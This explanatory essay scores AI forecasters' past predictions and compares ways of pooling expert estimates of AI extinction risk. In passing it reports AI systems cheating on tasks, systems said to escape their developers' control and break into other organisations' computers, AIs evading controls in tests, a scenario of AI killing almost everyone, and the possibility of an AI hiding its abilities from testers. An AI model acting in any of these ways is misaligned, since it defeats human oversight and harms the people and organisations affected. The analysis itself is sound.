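In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots reaching ordinary users, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and programs that answer hard questions by chaining many steps together. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

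A scenario is difficult to score because its details come without probabilities. If a story has 20 independent details, each 80 percent likely, about 16 should come true, but the chance that all 20 do is only about 1 percent. Critics and admirers can therefore both find details that support their view. Counting every detail is fairer, and by that standard the 2021 story did well. Luck is also a weaker explanation than usual, because few other people wrote such detailed forecasts at the time. If thousands had, one would probably have looked prophetic by chance.

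In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote, but he also reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had called it only their most likely single year and said their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ by years because a forecast of an arrival date usually has a long tail. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the scenario, gives an example in *My AI Opinions*. His most likely story has AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge work in 2031, but his median date is 2034, and he gives a 25 percent chance that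 it comes after 2045.

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were roughly on schedule. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, but the best score that summer was about 75 percent. People who grade their own predictions can be lenient, particularly about descriptions, but the authors did report that progress was slower than they had predicted.

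*AI 2027* forecast that an AI would outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress ran at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. This adjustment is crude because the scenario assumes that AI speeds up its own development. Still, an error of a year would be small compared with the errors of most forecasts in the field. The timing would not test the scenario's deadly ending, which depends on the AI's goals and on what people let it control.

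### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

The five years ended in 2021 with radiologists still in demand. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more of them than in 2016, and American hospitals were offering a record number of training places. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice would have been short of radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He deserves some credit for the direction, since in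 a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than the usual method and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. But radiologists still took part in the screening, and their job involves much more than reading scans.

Hinton understood neural networks better than almost anyone, but he had no special knowledge of how hospitals work. Kahneman and Klein's term "fractionated expertise" describes his mistake well. His present warning also combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with claims about what will happen once it can.

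Hinton is much less certain about the warning. According to Harford, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In 2024 he had said that his own view was above 50 percent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent to allow for people who disagreed with him. Lewis recommends keeping an impression, like the first of these 2024 figures, separate from an all-things-considered belief, like the second. Averaging Hinton's public figure with the estimates of more sceptical colleagues counts their views twice, because his figure already allows for them.

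### Things that language models would never do

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and led AI research at Meta for many years. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. The prediction failed, as language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun can object that models learn the answers to questions that become famous, and that talking about a table is different from clearing one, but his prediction was about what a model could learn from text.

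In March 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

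The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Newer models write long drafts and correct some of their errors as they go. If they correct 99 percent of them, the effective error rate e falls to 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about 90 percent of the time. The olympiad systems of 2025 needed long chains of reasoning to produce their proofs, and those proofs would have been almost impossible if LeCun's assumption had held. His argument was still useful because it identified what had to improve before long answers could be reliable.

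LeCun's broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has not been settled. Part of it can be checked in January 2030, because he predicted in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models as the central component of an AI system.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, has a more mixed record. In March 2022 he argued in an essay that deep learning, the method that trains these models, was "hitting a wall", but the models improved greatly over the following years. He had also collected simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, but GPT-4 could answer that one.

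For 2024, Marcus predicted that seven to ten models would reach about the level of GPT-4, that their makers would start a price war, that GPT-5 would either fail to appear or disappoint, and that nobody would find a robust fix for models making up answers. Most of this came true, though he underestimated the advance in mathematical reasoning late that year. A single score for his AI forecasts would hide that he predicted the industry's year well but was bad at judging which of the models' failures were permanent.

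### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has called most AI extinction scenarios preposterous. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward performance over truth. He wrote that he valued bets too, but that they should be about verifiable predictions. He admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and thinks careful engineering and independent oversight are the answer.

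Bets on human extinction are hard to arrange because anyone who correctly predicts it cannot collect. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If Caplan wins, the result will provide almost no evidence about whether the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent.

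Alexander replied with an open letter reviewing Pinker's record. According to the letter, Pinker doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would go on making mistakes like the one with the trophies. In 2023 he pointed out that current models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote that he doubted "it will improve exponentially". *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) confirms the outline of the 2022 dispute, in which Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities.

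Alexander had predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would overcome these failures just by being larger and training on more data. They did overcome them, though their developers had also improved the training methods. He now adds that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, although this is OpenAI's own claim. In his 2023 post, Pinker doubted that improvement would be exponential, which is a weaker claim than saying it would stop, and whether it has been exponential depends on the measure.

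Alexander concludes from this history that nobody has a good argument for placing a limit on AI just below human ability. That seems right, and it counts against confident scepticism, but it does not show that progress will reach any particular level. Alexander accepts that progress must level off eventually.

Pinker's main argument about danger does not depend on his forecasts of language models. He thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and that a system that can solve equations need not want power. On the same question, Alexander notes in his essay on his AI opinions that many current systems already cheat on their tasks, although he also finds language models surprisingly friendly. Neither the trophies nor the olympiad is evidence about whether cheating or friendliness will predominate as systems become more capable.

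Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes another of Pinker's objections, that people worried about AI stack dubious assumptions until they reach an alarming conclusion. Five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely have only a 33 percent chance of all being true. This is a good reason to be wary of long arguments, including arguments for safety, which can also require several things to go right. There may also be more than one route to disaster. Alexander thinks the multiplication favours optimists, because he can imagine many ways for people to solve the problem and a hostile AI would have to survive all of them.

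By November the dispute had turned to probability estimates. Pinker attributes to Alexander a probability between one in five and one in three that AI will extinguish humanity. Alexander's essay made a slightly different claim. It gave a 20 percent chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate the human population, given companies' present efforts on safety, and a 50 percent chance with only ordinary commercial incentives. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, similarly calls extinction forecasts prophecies in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

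Hinton, who is far more worried, largely agrees that nobody can give a sensible estimate. If that is right, it undermines a figure of 0.01 percent as much as one of 20 percent. It justifies wide uncertainty but does not support calling the danger preposterous.

### Who chose the predictions

Nobody assembled these records neutrally. Alexander chose which of Pinker's posts to reproduce, Garfinkel chose which of Yudkowsky's mistakes to list, and Kokotajlo's admirers usually repeat his most accurate predictions. Forecasters have long been selective about their own records too. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised the predictions that came true.

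The choice of which predictions to examine matters less when the forecaster agrees with the verdict. Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models is better evidence than posts picked out by an opponent. Without such an admission, a fair assessment would require someone with no stake in the result to collect every dated prediction the person made, including the dull ones, and decide how to score each before checking what happened. No one has done this for all of these people by the same rules.

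Their mistakes also overlap. LeCun, Marcus and Pinker all expected language models to keep failing at simple common sense, and the same few models proved all three wrong. Counting this as three separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against sceptics, just as counting four AI benchmarks as separate surprises would exaggerate the evidence against superforecasters.

### From what AI can do to what it will do

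Even a long and fair record of forecasting AI's abilities might be weak evidence of skill at forecasting harm. Yudkowsky and Christiano differed by a factor of two on the olympiad but differ far more on the danger. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. If "almost certain" means 95 percent, their odds of disaster differ by a factor of 76 (19 to 1 against 1 to 4), though the two statements describe slightly different events. Even if skill at forecasting abilities carried over fully to forecasting harm, the 2-to-1 evidence from the bet would be small compared with that gap.

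Marcus has doubted AI's abilities as firmly as anyone, but he still worries about careless people using unreliable AI, a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, too, people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk.

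Evidence about harm has to come from what AI systems do when they can cause it. The Los Angeles Times describes how several systems escaped their developers' control in 2026 and broke into other organisations' computers. Its columnist blames the people who encouraged this behaviour and stopped watching, while others see an early form of what Yudkowsky predicted. These incidents are far more direct evidence on the disagreement than examination scores, because the two sides expect different results as developers improve their controls.

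### Scoring arguments instead of people

Alexander once used Pinker as an example to give a good reason for separating the two kinds of score, in a passage Stafforini reproduces in *Steven Pinker*. Alexander had heard people say that they lost all respect for Pinker over his remarks on AI, and he thought respect was beside the point. He saw Pinker as a source of ideas for readers to evaluate, and even if half of them were false, readers could reject those and keep the rest. Alexander is less detached in his 2026 letter, where he promises to move on from Pinker's arguments to impugning Pinker's honour.

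Scoring an argument means writing down what it implies that its rivals do not, and then checking. The main arguments in these disputes have fared as follows:

| Argument | What it implied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach common sense about the physical world | Models keep failing simple questions about objects | Wrong |
| Errors multiply as answers get longer | Long proofs are almost always faulty | Wrong for models that check their work |
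| Larger models improve at nearly everything | Later models overcome GPT-3's failures | Right, with help from better training |
| One small project can leap ahead with little computing power | A sudden, lasting lead for one team | Wrong so far |
| Intelligence does not bring a wish for power | Capable systems stay within their instructions | Disputed |
| A superintelligence would by default kill everyone | No agreed test before it exists | Untested |

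Yudkowsky argued for the fourth and sixth claims, and the failure of one is only indirect evidence against the other. Scoring by argument also uses the evidence more efficiently, because one person may make five checkable forecasts in a decade, while dozens of people can test the same argument on different questions.

The method has weaknesses. Supporters can reinterpret an argument after it fails, as LeCun's supporters might by redefining what it means to understand a table. Many arguments imply nothing definite. Laypeople may also be unable to follow an argument, which is why Goldman relied so heavily on track records. Records are also the only way to learn how far to trust a person's confidence. Hinton called it completely obvious that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, and in 2008 Yudkowsky was highly confident about the shape AI progress would take. When either man says he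 is nearly sure of something new, a listener can reasonably assign it a lower probability than he does and still examine his argument step by step.

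## Combining conflicting estimates of AI risk

Someone who can't decide which forecaster to trust may look for a figure that represents the whole field. The best-known one comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has run four times since 2016. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), uses answers from December 2024. The researchers' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. In 2023 the median was 5 percent.

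### What the 10 percent refers to

AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and set no deadline. Its *FAQ* on methods says the wording covers outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. The group does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence in written comments that the share is low. Headlines about the 2023 round omitted this distinction and, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, all reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

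The middle of the range also does not show how far apart the answers were. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives the quartiles for 2024: a quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 percent or less, and three-quarters answered 25 percent or less. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had given the highest answer possible for their quarter, they would have contributed only (1 + 10 + 25)/4, or 9 points, to the mean of 18.3. The most worried quarter therefore contributed at least half of the mean, and their own average was between 37 and 62 percent.

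Small changes in wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for the general version, 10 percent for the version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5 percent for the version about the next 100 years. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each researcher answered only one version. But mentioning a particular route to disaster may have made it easier to imagine, as it did when Tetlock's experts split a question into scenarios. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that in 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction,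 depending on the question.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The survey's questions about timing show a much larger effect of wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines both in terms of what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. In the 2024 answers, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations.

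An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The estimated date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture a list of things done at a computer when asked about tasks, and a surgeon or a judge when asked about occupations.

Neither date alone is an adequate summary of the field's view. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting two points on the resulting distribution. For the 2023 answers, these were a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range is less convenient to quote than a single date, but it reflects the researchers' answers more accurately.

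The date for tasks has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers may have been responding to real progress. But Sarma and colleagues leave open another explanation, which is that people have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and 2042 was 18 years after the 2024 survey.

### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main worry about such a low response rate is that people who fear AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tries to prevent this with an invitation that does not mention risk and, in 2023, a payment of $50. In that round 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because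 the questions on extinction annoyed them.

AI Impacts also looked at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. In 2023 their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as the median for all respondents. This is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers who were already very worried about AI. It also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

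We don't know how the 90 percent who didn't reply would have answered. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If only 30 percent of nonrespondents would have given a figure that high, the share for the whole field would be about 32 percent, and the median would be well below 10 percent. Whatever the nonrespondents think, about 760 published AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so it is wrong to say that the people who work on AI are unconcerned.

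Staff at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. In 2023, women replied about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often and gave higher estimates of risk.

A survey without any of these precautions can give a very different number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 2026 study of a Harvard audience who answered almost the same question before a talk. Their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they answered two years after the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers.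 The models agreed with the researchers' median, but this is almost no additional evidence, since they learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

### Who is an expert on what AI will do

Researchers who build AI know most about what it can do and how fast it is improving, but this does not make them experts on human extinction. Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed how badly they can misjudge what happens outside the laboratory. Safety researchers have studied how AI systems misbehave, though many chose the work because they were already worried about AI. Economists know how slowly businesses usually adopt new machines. Superforecasters are good at estimating probabilities, but they earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a year.

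The people building AI also disagree among themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for firms whose value depends on people expecting rapid progress.

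In 2017, Lewis proposed a compromise that uses all these people's judgements by splitting the question and asking each group about the part it knows. Suppose AI researchers give a 60 percent chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2060. Safety researchers give a 20 percent chance that such an AI would then act against its developers' wishes on a large scale. Specialists in security, disease and government give a 25 percent chance that nobody would stop it before it caused a catastrophe. The product is 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse. But if someone objects that the answer should be 30 percent, the others can ask which of the three numbers is wrong.

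### Same event, same date, same conditions

Before combining estimates, one has to check that they measure the same thing. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, several AI researchers publicly gave alarming figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three: Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about 50 percent; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly 70 percent. The table shows these beside the survey's median and one figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

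| Who | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI Impacts survey | 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None |
| Expert panel | 1% | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Rapid AI progress |

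The average of these numbers is about 28 percent, but it is not the probability of anything. Sometimes one can convert an estimate before combining it. Williams's 70 percent applies only if governments and companies do nothing. Converting it requires two more numbers that only he can supply, the chance that they will act and the risk if they do. If he thought there was an even chance that they would act, and that this would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40 percent.

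Estimates that cover different periods are harder to convert. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years would grow to about 55 percent over 75 years. But people who expect the danger to come with the first superhuman systems think most of the risk falls in a few years, so they would reject that calculation. Deadlines can also change when estimates are reported. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly on "the next decade", but the summary above the article gives the deadline for human extinction as "this decade", which is about six years shorter.

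Unstated conditions can be more misleading. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20 percent without regulation and 1 percent with it, and is 90 percent sure that regulation is coming. The overall forecast is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 percent. A minister who read this figure and decided that regulation was unnecessary would raise the risk to 20 percent.

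### A panel of 272 experts and 24 risks

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives two estimates of 10 percent close together. Hinton's is for AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. The other is for events that could be thousands of times smaller, and comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

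The MIT study used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts revise their answers. Anonymity means that nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public or lose face by changing their mind. The study had three rounds, in late 2025.

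It can be hard to tell why experts on a panel changed their estimates. Suppose five experts start at 2, 4, 10, 20 and 40 percent and finish at 8, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The first expert may have read about a kind of attack they had never considered, in which case the revision reflects new information. But if that expert simply moved towards the group's median, the panel has lost an independent opinion, and its agreement looks stronger than it is.

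IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that experts judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. With cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five categories above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

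These figures look alarming largely because the threshold is low. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output. Unemployment or environmental damage could exceed it without killing anyone, and both were among the five categories that stayed above 10 percent. An expert could accept both these figures and the Forecasting Research Institute's 1 percent estimate for 2030, which was for the deaths of more than 800 million people.

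The percentages also depend on how the risks are divided into categories. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. If all 18 described the same few events, it could be little more than 10 percent. The categories do overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under "weapons and cyberattacks", "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics". Dividing the same dangers into 50 categories would give a longer list of smaller numbers. The ranking is therefore more useful than the individual percentages, but the experts were divided on that too. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8 percent of their lists of the three greatest concerns.

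### Three ways to combine five numbers

Suppose five people have agreed on the event, the date and the conditions, and still give 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 90 percent. Their mean is 25 percent and their median is 10 percent. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. One multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

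odds: 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333, 9

fifth root of their product ≈ 0.080

probability = 0.080/1.080 ≈ 7.4%

This is the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is 4.7 percent for the disaster and 58.2 percent for its absence, which do not add up to 100 percent. Scaling both by the same factor so that they do gives 7.4 percent for the disaster again.

The three rules respond differently when one person changes their answer:

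| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five estimates | 25.2% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 25.2% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Middle falls from 10% to 2% | 23.6% | 2% | 5.4% |
| Highest rises from 90% to 99% | 27.0% | 10% | 11.5% |

The mean is appropriate if one of the five has the correct model of the world and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, and the combined probability is 25 percent. The 90 percent estimate contributes 18 of those 25 percentage points. High estimates therefore have great influence on the mean, while lowering an already very low estimate barely changes it.

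The median uses only the order of the answers, which limits the influence of people who exaggerate. But it also discards any information in how far the extreme answers are from the rest.

The geometric mean of odds treats each answer as an estimate of the same quantity that is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. One advantage is that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the result is 13.9 percent whether the five people update before or after combining their estimates. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, updating first gives 31 percent and combining first gives 40.

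But this rule gives enormous influence to tiny probabilities, which people are worst at judging. A single answer of zero makes the combined odds zero. The AI Impacts survey had answers of both 0 and 100 percent, so their geometric mean is undefined. An analyst would have to replace the zeros with a small probability, and choosing one in 1,000 rather than one in a billion would change the result.

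None of the three rules is right for every purpose. The usual refinements don't help much with AI risk, because there are no scored test questions for setting weights, and extremising assumes a starting point of 50 percent. It is most useful to report the five original estimates and how much the combined estimate depends on the rule.

### The objection that these numbers mean nothing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy and make personal hunches look precise. They considered three ways to get a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as an insurer counts fires in thousands of similar houses, but extinction caused by AI has no such set of cases, or reference class. The second is to calculate from tested laws, as an astronomer does for the path of an asteroid, but no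 such model exists for AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they argued nobody can validate, because a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare or unique events.

They also argued that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept even if they disagree about AI, and that a number from somebody's intuition is not such a reason.

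Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in the FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government is betting on the size of the danger whether it restricts AI or leaves it alone. She would rather hear the guesses of many well-informed people than leave the guess unstated. She accepts that the forecasts are rough, and thinks they are a better reason to study the risk urgently than to act on the exact figures.

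She is right that inaction also relies on a judgement, but that does not justify the particular number. A decision to act implies only that the probability is above some threshold, so a government can act without claiming to know whether the risk is 3 percent or 30 percent.

Another reply is that the lack of a model may be temporary. Specialists had only an overall judgement of the chance of a severe reactor accident until Rasmussen's team calculated it. Researchers can already count how often AI systems evade controls in tests, but they still dispute how such misbehaviour would lead to a catastrophe, whereas Rasmussen's team knew how a failed pump led to a melted core.

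As noted earlier, people who answered in odds gave far lower figures than people who answered in percentages, which also gives some support to the objection about validation. AI Impacts doubts that the answer format explains its results. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would presumably round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave answers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who had not. This makes it less likely that respondents grossly misunderstood percentages, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

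Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against any policy that depends on a precise estimate of AI risk. Their case is much weaker against a policy that is worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, because a regulator can justify it to the public without requiring people to accept one person's number.

### Reporting disagreement without averaging it

Unlike the surveys, the International AI Safety Report gives no combined probability that people could lose control of AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It then sets out the evidence on what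 current systems can do and the limits of that evidence.

Listing each camp's position separately avoids presenting 10 percent as the view of a field in which many people hold quite different views. Readers can also see which findings would bring the camps together. However, the list does not show how many people hold each position, so a minister could choose whichever one suited the government's existing policy and quote the report in support. Adding the quartiles from the AI Impacts survey would make this harder, since they show that a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and about a quarter gave 25 percent or more.

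### Choosing without a probability

Planners who distrust probabilities can compare policies across several possible futures. In the example below, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Compulsory safety tests before release cost 1 unit and prevent the catastrophe one time in ten. A five-year pause in training the most powerful systems costs 50 units and prevents it half the time. In a third future, the pause backfires because careful developers stop work and careless ones take the lead. The full 1,000 units are then lost, whereas the expected loss would have been 400 units if the careful developers had kept working. The table shows the expected cost of each policy in each future.

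| | No danger | Danger, pause helps | Danger, pause backfires | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 450 |
| Release tests | 1 | 901 | 361 | 351 |
| Five-year pause | 50 | 550 | 1,050 | 689 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the best policy for that future. If there is danger and a pause would help, the tests cost 901 and the pause costs 550, so choosing the tests carries a regret of 351. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose the tests. So would one who wants to minimise the largest possible cost, because the tests cost at most 901.

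The method does not require anyone to say how likely each future is, but someone still has to choose which futures to include in the table, and that choice can determine the result. Without the third future, for example, the pause would have the smallest regret, at 50 units, and the smallest worst cost, at 550. The method also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. To keep out absurd futures, planners have to decide which ones are too improbable to include, which is a rough estimate of probability.

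A third approach is to agree now on what would justify stronger action later. A law could require a pause only if testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave this about a 1 percent chance by 2030. If a pause would do 50 units of harm, a sceptic would expect the law to do 1 percent of that, or half a unit. A worried expert would get the pause in the situation they fear. The two could therefore support the same law without agreeing on the risk. The law would fail if an AI hid its abilities from the testers, or if a government ignored the finding.

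### The same choice at 2 percent and at 20

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey did not draw one policy from their estimates. Asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. By the rule used for Szilard and Fermi's dispute over secrecy, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above C / (e × L), its cost divided by the loss it would prevent on average if the danger is real. If the third future is set aside, the figures from the example give:

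| | Threshold | Expected benefit at 2% | Expected benefit at 20% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests | 1% | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Five-year pause | 10% | 10 | 100 | 50 |

The tests are worth their cost whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent, so two people who disagree tenfold about the risk can both vote for them. A comment under Hanania's article similarly argues that a risk of either 2 or 17 percent would justify trying to cut it by several orders of magnitude. That is true of inexpensive precautions, but the pause is not worth its cost if the risk is 2 percent, though it is easily worth it at 20 percent.

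The case for the pause depends partly on how the estimates are pooled. The five estimates, which range from 0.1 to 90 percent, have a mean of 25 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold and so favours the pause. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 7.4 percent, which counts against it, and their median is exactly at the threshold. But the loss of 1,000 units is as uncertain as the probability. Someone who included future generations and put the loss at 10,000 units would have a threshold of 1 percent, and would support the pause whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 20 percent.
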